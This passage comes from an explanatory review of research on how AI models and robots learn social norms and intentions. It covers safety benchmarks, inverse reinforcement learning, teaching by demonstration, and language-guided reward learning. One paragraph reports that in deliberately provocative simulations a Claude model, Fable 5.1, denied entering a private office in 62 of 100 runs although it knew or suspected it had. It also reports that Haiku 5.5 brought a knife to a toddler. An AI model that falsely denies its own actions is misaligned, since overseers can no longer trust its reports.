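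*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested newer models on 1,200 of these conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly classified 88.4% as safe or unsafe, and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.2%. But a rule that labelled a picture unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels scored 82.3%, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models. The safe and unsafe pictures came from different sources, and the unsafe ones were usually larger. Robot models use the same kind of shortcut when the camera angle reveals the task.

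Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of pictures with matching sizes. The rule's score fell to 50%, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%. Some weak clues remained in the image files, but they are unlikely to explain a score as high as Claude's.

Models can also detect a danger without responding to it. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, gave the dangerous scene a higher risk score in 88% of the original pairs, but correctly labelled both scenes in only 40%. In another test, it answered the users' requests without being told to consider safety, and mentioned a risk in 55% of its answers about dangerous scenes and 45% of those about safe ones. It might well, therefore, give a user standing on the track advice on shutter speeds without warning them of the danger.

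Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks focus on robots. The original version appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also proposed written "constitutions" to guide robots' behaviour. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), using real injury reports to create questions about text, images and video. It tests, for example, whether a model knows that a robot shouldn't hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. According to *ARC* (2026), models understood risks better from text than from video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. Barrios and Barrios tested 14 small open models on ASIMOV, and the best reached 77.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

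In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks people for help (The Next Web, *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same six everyday situations, both as text descriptions and as simulations in which the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always acted safely and honestly in the text version, but they often misunderstood what was around them when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate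 how often a robot would do such things in an ordinary home.

### Learning a rule nobody has written down

General knowledge is less useful for a rule that exists only in one office or family. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary rules, such as forbidding a particular door or requiring a queue to zigzag, so that models couldn't have read about them. An AI newcomer enters a simulated café or shop and watches other characters for 200 steps while pursuing its own task. It can break the hidden rule, but any character that does gets a red cross. Afterwards, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

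Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol knew the rule from the start, it succeeded in 90.7%, so it failed mainly because it hadn't worked the rule out. People succeeded in 88%, but this counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules.

The models learned most from their own red crosses, less from other characters' crosses, and hardly anything from watching characters comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly inferred that characters must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It observed 173 such moves by others that went unpunished, but dropped the rule only after it received a cross itself. Since every violation in this world earns a cross, a single unpunished move should have been enough to disprove the rule. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the rules, which raised its success on new ones from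 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour.

### Sharing onions

Norms also differ between cultural groups. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether IRL could learn these differences from behaviour. The team included Andrew Meltzoff, who ran the lamp experiment with infants.

Three hundred adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, were recruited to play a cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds per round to make as many onion soups as possible. In the first and third rounds, the player's onions were close to the stove, while a partner in the next kitchen had to walk much farther. The player could leave onions for the partner on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time, so the player scored fewer points. The players didn't know that the partner was a computer program.

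In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The groups overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. In the second round, players had the worse kitchen, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between the cultural groups was statistically significant only in the first round.

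Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to infer a reward function for each group. The one for Latino players assigned more value to having an onion on the bridge, and it still favoured sharing more than the other did in six new kitchen layouts. They also transferred the values to a different task, in which an agent could donate money to a poorer agent, and the agent based on Latino players donated more often. They had to specify by hand that an onion in the game corresponded to money in the new task. They haven't yet tested whether Latino and White people differ in the same way when donating.

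The study shows that IRL can reproduce an average difference between two samples, but it is less clear that the difference reflects stable cultural values. A short experience of being helped also changed how much people shared, and the players had no money at stake. The researchers didn't ask what players thought or intended, so a player who shared nothing may have been selfish or just following the instruction to make as much soup as possible. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A reward function learned from one version of that game could wrongly predict how the same men would play the other.

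### What people do and what they approve of

An accurate model of a group's behaviour may not be a model of its norms. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. If everyone in an office takes the lift, that is probably just a habit, and nobody will mind if a newcomer uses the stairs. But if everyone leaves dirty mugs in the sink and complains about it, a robot that imitated them would be doing something they disapprove of. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge a more serious version of this problem, in which an AI system learns a group's prejudices along with its generosity.

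Current models can be misled by what they see people doing. In a pilot study, *EgoGapBench* (2026) added a fifth option to 543 EgoNormia questions. When the added option described an action visible in the video, models often chose it and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action instead did not have this effect.

Reactions are better evidence of approval than frequency is. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that using the stairs breaks a rule. People frown at 30% of trips by stairs if there is a rule, and at 2% if there isn't. One frown raises the probability of a rule to about 94%. One trip without a frown lowers it only from 50% to 42%, and five such trips lower it to 16%. But if everyone always takes the lift, the newcomer will never see how people react to someone who uses the stairs.

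Li and colleagues tested whether a model could use reactions in this way. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit unrelated to the rule. Breaking the habit brought no red cross. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight rules, but the habit seems to have made the other two harder to learn.

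A frown in real life is harder to interpret than a red cross in a simulation. It may come from one irritable colleague or be about something else. Punishment can also show what people enforce rather than what they approve of, as when a bully drives everyone else off a public bench. An observer can look for other signs, such as whether bystanders side with the person who objects, whether people apologise when caught, and whether they behave differently when they think they are alone. It also matters whether complying is inconvenient. When people take the corridor even though going through the bathroom would be quicker, habit explains their choice less well than it explains taking the lift.

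## Reducing the ambiguity with words, questions and deliberate teaching

A resident carrying laundry along the corridor isn't usually trying to teach anyone the house rules. If she knew a robot was learning from her, she could stop at the bathroom door, knock, wait for an answer and only then take the corridor. The extra steps don't get the laundry done sooner, but they let the robot see that the rule depends on whether someone is inside. She could also tell the robot this directly or answer its question.

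### Showing and doing

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a father who ties his daughter's shoes to show her how. He wants the shoes tied, and he wants her to learn. People demonstrating how to tie laces work slowly, exaggerate their movements, and pause at important steps or repeat them. If the father were alone and in a hurry, a pause might mean only that he had lost his grip. In a demonstration, it suggests the step matters, because his daughter can assume he paused for her benefit.

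Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, had already turned this idea into a model. It begins with a learner who assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and who infers the reward function using the noisy-rational rule and Bayes' rule. The teacher anticipates those inferences and favours demonstrations that lead to the right one:

P(demonstration | reward, teaching) is proportional to P(reward | demonstration)^α

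The term on the right is the probability that the learner would give to the true reward function after seeing the demonstration. α (alpha) represents how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. For example, someone teaching the concept of even numbers would choose "2, 18, 202" over "2, 2, 2", because "2, 2, 2" could suggest that only the number 2 counts.

The tea table example shows how much this can change the meaning of a movement. Suppose, as before, that 70% of people who are clearing take a cup by the body, compared with 40% of people who are drinking, and that both intentions are equally likely. A learner who sees a guest take the cup by the body will be 64% confident that she is clearing. Now suppose the guest is teaching, with α at 4. She will take the cup by the body 93% of the time if she wants to teach clearing, and only 8% of the time if she wants to teach drinking.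 A learner who knows this will be 92% confident that the same grasp means clearing.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach in this way. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others earned one if a partner, who would see their path without knowing the goal, did well. To reach one of the goals, a player could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also fitted another goal, so going up first was clearer. For the two goals that offered such a choice, people whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer path in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. The group with partners favoured the clearer path even though the end of either path would reveal the goal.

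In the harder second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the finish, but a route that crosses only white tiles reveals little about the coloured ones. People who were teaching took detours through several safe colours, stayed on them even when white tiles were available, and went back and forth between them. Standard IRL programs also learned more from these demonstrations, although such programs assume that nobody is teaching.

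The same reasoning may help explain why infants copied Meltzoff's head touch. An infant who thinks the adult is showing her something has a reason to copy an odd method that she would otherwise ignore.

Deliberate teaching can't resolve every ambiguity. Nadia, who likes a clear table, and Omar, who likes carrying cups to the sink, would make every choice in their kitchen with the same probabilities. A learner who assumes they are simply doing the task will give any path the same probability under both reward functions, even if Nadia designed the path as a lesson. To teach the difference, she would have to use words or take the learner to a room where she and Omar behave differently.

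### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made teaching part of the problem. It describes a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee. Because the robot will act on whatever it learns, the person has a reason to teach it, and it has a reason to learn.

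In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ (theta) to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02 points, instead of one of each, worth 1 point. A robot that expects this, and initially considers every value of θ equally likely, will infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ will be 0.25, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points to her. But if she makes one of each, the robot will infer that she likes them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 points. She gives up 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

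A person who considers just her own turn would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but a person who also takes the robot into account does so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even when a robot's program assumes that they are just doing the task well.

The researchers also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, using 500 sets of reward values. In one case, an efficient demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration visited both rewarding areas. Across the simulations, the robot earned more reward after instructive demonstrations. It learned best when it expected the person's choices to be neither random nor perfect.

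*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games, which made it possible to study larger ones. In the solutions, the person taught the robot, the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching, and she received more reward as a result.

These solutions require the person and the robot to coordinate their strategies, which real people and robots can't be relied on to do. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell lists two more simplifications: the person's preferences never change, and the state of the world is fully observable. Hadfield-Menell doesn't consider this model accurate. The second simplification excludes the robot whose camera shows the cup but not the empty plates.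 A guest can't choose a good lesson for that robot unless she knows what it can see.

### Mistaking doing for teaching

A robot that expects teaching will misread people who aren't teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone just walking somewhere uses it half the time, while someone teaching always uses it, to show that it is allowed.

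Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that grass is forbidden and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking, its confidence will rise to 67%. If it assumes that she is teaching, it will be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that wrongly assumes she is just walking will still be right about the grass, but less confident than it could be. A robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching may avoid grass for ever because one person happened to prefer the pavement.

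Milli and Dragan proved that, when a person and a robot share the same reward, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes she isn't. A person who isn't teaching does at least as well with a robot that assumes this as with one that assumes she is teaching. If she then begins to teach the first robot, the result improves or stays the same, because she aims her teaching at that robot. The proof assumes that people's attempts to teach don't make things worse.

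They tested this on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, and the robot that wrongly assumed people were teaching did significantly worse, as predicted. More surprisingly, assuming teaching didn't help even with people who had been asked to teach. The robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did slightly better with them too, though not significantly.

One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary behaviour. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%. But that was still higher than the other robot's, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the simulation left out.

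A model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about them. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, adapted here to cups. Suppose three guests are drinking, and two take the cup by the handle and one by the rim. Six others are clearing, and two take it by the rim and four by the body. Model A matches these proportions exactly. Model B is the same except that it wrongly predicts that two-thirds of people who are clearing take the rim, so Model A predicts the grasps better. But suppose the robot's prior treats drinking and clearing as equally likely. When someone takes the rim, the robot infers a 50% chance that the person is clearing if it uses Model A, and 67% if it uses Model B. Model B's inference is better because its error happens to compensate for the mistaken prior, and two of the three guests who took the rim were in fact clearing.

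It is therefore safer for a robot to assume that a person is behaving ordinarily unless it has good evidence that they are teaching, such as hearing them say, "Watch this."

### Saying what matters

A demonstration shows one way to do a task, but not which facts the demonstrator took into account. An instruction can name those facts. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations and instructions to learn how people want a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person.

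The system represents each moment of the task with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. If the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", a language model produces a mask, which marks which of these numbers are relevant. During training, the system adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the reward function if its output changes. The reward function must therefore fit the demonstrations without depending on the table or the person. The system could delete the irrelevant numbers instead, but then it couldn't recover if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant.

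Instructions can be vague too. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm took a longer path around the table, the person probably meant the table. The same reasoning identified a forbidden room from the route nobody took, but here the instruction already establishes that the person was avoiding something.

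Hwang and colleagues simulated people who wanted the mug close to or far from certain things, or held at a certain angle. They scored each learned reward function by how often it picked the path the simulated person would prefer. With clear instructions, Masked IRL did well after five demonstrations of each preference. To do equally well, a method that received the same instructions but no masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and one that deleted the irrelevant numbers needed up to 33% more.

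When instructions were vague, the language model's clarifications included the right one 76.4% of the time. The table shows how well its masks picked out the relevant numbers.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified using the demonstration | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

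Clarification mainly stopped the model from marking too much. It recovered about two-thirds of the precision lost to vagueness, but each vague instruction in this test concerned only one object. "Stay away" would be harder to interpret if the speaker were avoiding both the laptop and the person.

The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations in which two experts guided a real robot arm by hand. Masked IRL chose paths whose shortfall from the best available paths was 44.8% smaller than with the method without masks.

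The words still don't explain why the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop. If the person is worried about spilling coffee, an empty mug can go anywhere. A robot that has learned only that the laptop's position matters will steer an empty mug around the laptop too.

### Looking before reaching

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze can reveal their target while the hand could still be heading for several objects. In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to use this connection. They assembled more than 150 million frames of first-person video with recordings of people's hands and gaze. Given an image and an instruction, the model first predicts where a person would look, then uses that point to help choose its movements. If the instruction changes for the same image, the predicted point moves to a different object. On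 average, the prediction was off by 4.8% of the image's diagonal.

In six simulated tasks, the model succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 43% for the best competing method. With distracting objects in the scene, the rates were 28% and 22%. On real robots, the model's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. A version trained on the same data without the gaze step did worse, so predicting gaze itself seems to have helped.

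Li and colleagues describe this as learning why people act, but the "intention" their model predicts is only a point in an image. The model is given the task in an instruction and predicts where someone doing that task would look. An observer without the instruction has to infer the task from the person's gaze. A guest who glances at the sink before taking a cup is probably clearing it away, but if she looks only at the cup, she could be about to drink from it or clear it away. Gaze can also mislead when a person is checking for obstacles or admiring the china.

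### Choosing what to watch

A learner can arrange an informative scene instead of waiting for one, as Gergely and colleagues did when they changed whether the adult's hands were free. For example, a robot that thinks a guest is equally likely to want to drink or to clear the table can choose where to put the cups before she reaches for one.

If the robot puts out a single cup with its handle to the wall, the guest will take it by the body whether she wants to drink or clear it away, and the robot's guess will be right 50% of the time. If it turns the handle towards her, drinkers use the handle 60% of the time and clearers use the body 70% of the time, so guessing from the grip will be right 65% of the time. If it instead puts out a full cup and a dirty one side by side, and 95% of drinkers take the full cup and 95% of clearers take the dirty one, it can guess correctly 95% of the time from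 a single choice. The robot can compare these scenes before the guest moves by predicting what she would do in each one under each intention.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed how much this choice can help in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They split a person's reward into a known part that depends on the task and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as a concern for safety. The learner can change the known part and observe what the person does.

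Suppose a clear table is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 point to Nadia, and a cluttered one is worth zero. In the first task, the learner adds no points for either, and she clears the table, so a clear table must be worth at least zero. The learner then deducts half a point for a clear table, and she leaves the clutter, so the value must be between 0 and 0.5. Each new task halves the range, and after ten tasks the learner knows the value to within about 0.002 points. It can run the same search for every other state at once, so a larger house doesn't require more demonstrations.

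The method requires Nadia to choose perfectly and to have the same underlying preferences in every task. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the state, but Omar's don't. The learner must also be able to set any task, and few households would agree to tasks that charge them for being tidy.

When the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward function. Amin and colleagues therefore let it propose a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposed plan is significantly worse than hers. They proved that the number of these corrections has a limit that grows with the number of unknown reward values but not with the number of tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner gets little new information about her reward function, but it can already do the task.

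Asking is often easier than rearranging the cups. When CASPER offers to finish a task, the user's answer confirms or rejects its guess. But the answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Bensch and Hellström's robot, which had 32 interpretations left after seeing someone grip a green ball, would need five such questions. Hwang and colleagues note that, for the same reason, systems that learn from people's choices between pairs of options often need thousands of answers. The teacher could instead settle the matter by saying "balls of any colour".

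### A demonstration for the task at hand

A robot may also need to know which of its existing skills a situation calls for. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but can't tell the packing order from the scene, so it needs a demonstration. If someone gives one just before the robot starts, the robot can follow the order without retraining.

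*Any2Act*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), is a robot model built to work this way. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million recordings of people steering robots through about 10,000 tasks. They paired recordings of the same task in different places, and the model learned to reproduce the actions in one after seeing the other. Because the rooms and objects differed, it couldn't succeed by replaying the movements. To learn from a video of a person, the system first re-enacts the video with a simulated robot. It then follows the demonstration one short stretch at a time, and goes back to an earlier stretch if, for example, it drops something.

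Any2Act succeeded in 57.5% of trials on six new tasks after a single demonstration of each. The better of two vision-language-action models succeeded in 47.5%, although the researchers had trained it on 50 demonstrations of each task. A version of Any2Act that received only the instruction succeeded in 13.7%, so the demonstration evidently supplied much of the information the robot needed.

Ren and colleagues then gave the robot demonstrations that conflicted with the instruction, for example by showing a different object or a different order of steps. For each of six tasks, they ran 50 trials with a matching demonstration and 50 with a conflicting one.

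| Demonstration | Completed the instructed task | Followed the instructed order |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the instruction | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| Conflicted with it | 23.7% | 43.3% |

In two tasks where the order was easy to confuse, the robot followed the instructed order in only 14% and 32% of the trials where the instruction and demonstration conflicted. It tended to copy the demonstration instead. That is useful when the instruction is vague, but less so when the demonstrator has made a mistake. A person who heard "fruit first, then the vase" and saw the opposite would probably ask which was right.

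When a person gives a demonstration at the moment of use, that person also interprets the context instead of the robot. A robot trained on old recordings of tea parties has to infer when guests clear the table. If the host demonstrates clearing now, he has already decided that tea is over. The robot then depends on the host having chosen a demonstration that suits the situation, and on the situation staying the same until the robot has finished.

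### What remains difficult

The meaning of words also depends on context. In an example from *Communication in Action*, a friend says, "I ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator." This is literally true even if the friend ate all of it, but a listener will expect to find some left, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned finishing it. Similarly, "Clear the table" means something different before a meal, when the table may be covered in homework, than it does afterwards. Because speaking is itself an action, interpreting an instruction raises the same problem of inferring what someone means from what they do.

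Words can also fail when the speaker and listener notice different things. *Show or Tell?* uses a cooperative game to test this. When the teacher and learner perceived different things, teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. If a host says "take the chipped one" to a robot whose camera can't make out the chip, the robot can't tell which cup he means. He could hand it the cup instead, but the robot wouldn't learn that he chose it because of the chip.

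In such cases, the teacher may not realise what the learner is missing. The teachers in the coloured-tile experiment knew that only the colours were in doubt, because they had all played the game as learners first. A host has never had to learn through a robot's narrow camera, so he may carefully demonstrate how to hold a cup, which the robot already knows, without thinking to mention that he clears the plates only when they are empty.

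The robot could ask, but people tire of questions, especially ones with obvious answers. Suppose the robot loses one point for interrupting a guest and ten for taking away a cup she wanted to drink from. It should then ask only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is wrong. After seeing her take the cup by the body, a robot that assumes she is just having tea is 64% confident that she is clearing, so it asks. A robot that assumes she is teaching is 92% confident, so it takes the cup without asking. If she wasn't teaching, the robot's wrong assumption has also stopped it from asking the question that would have corrected it.
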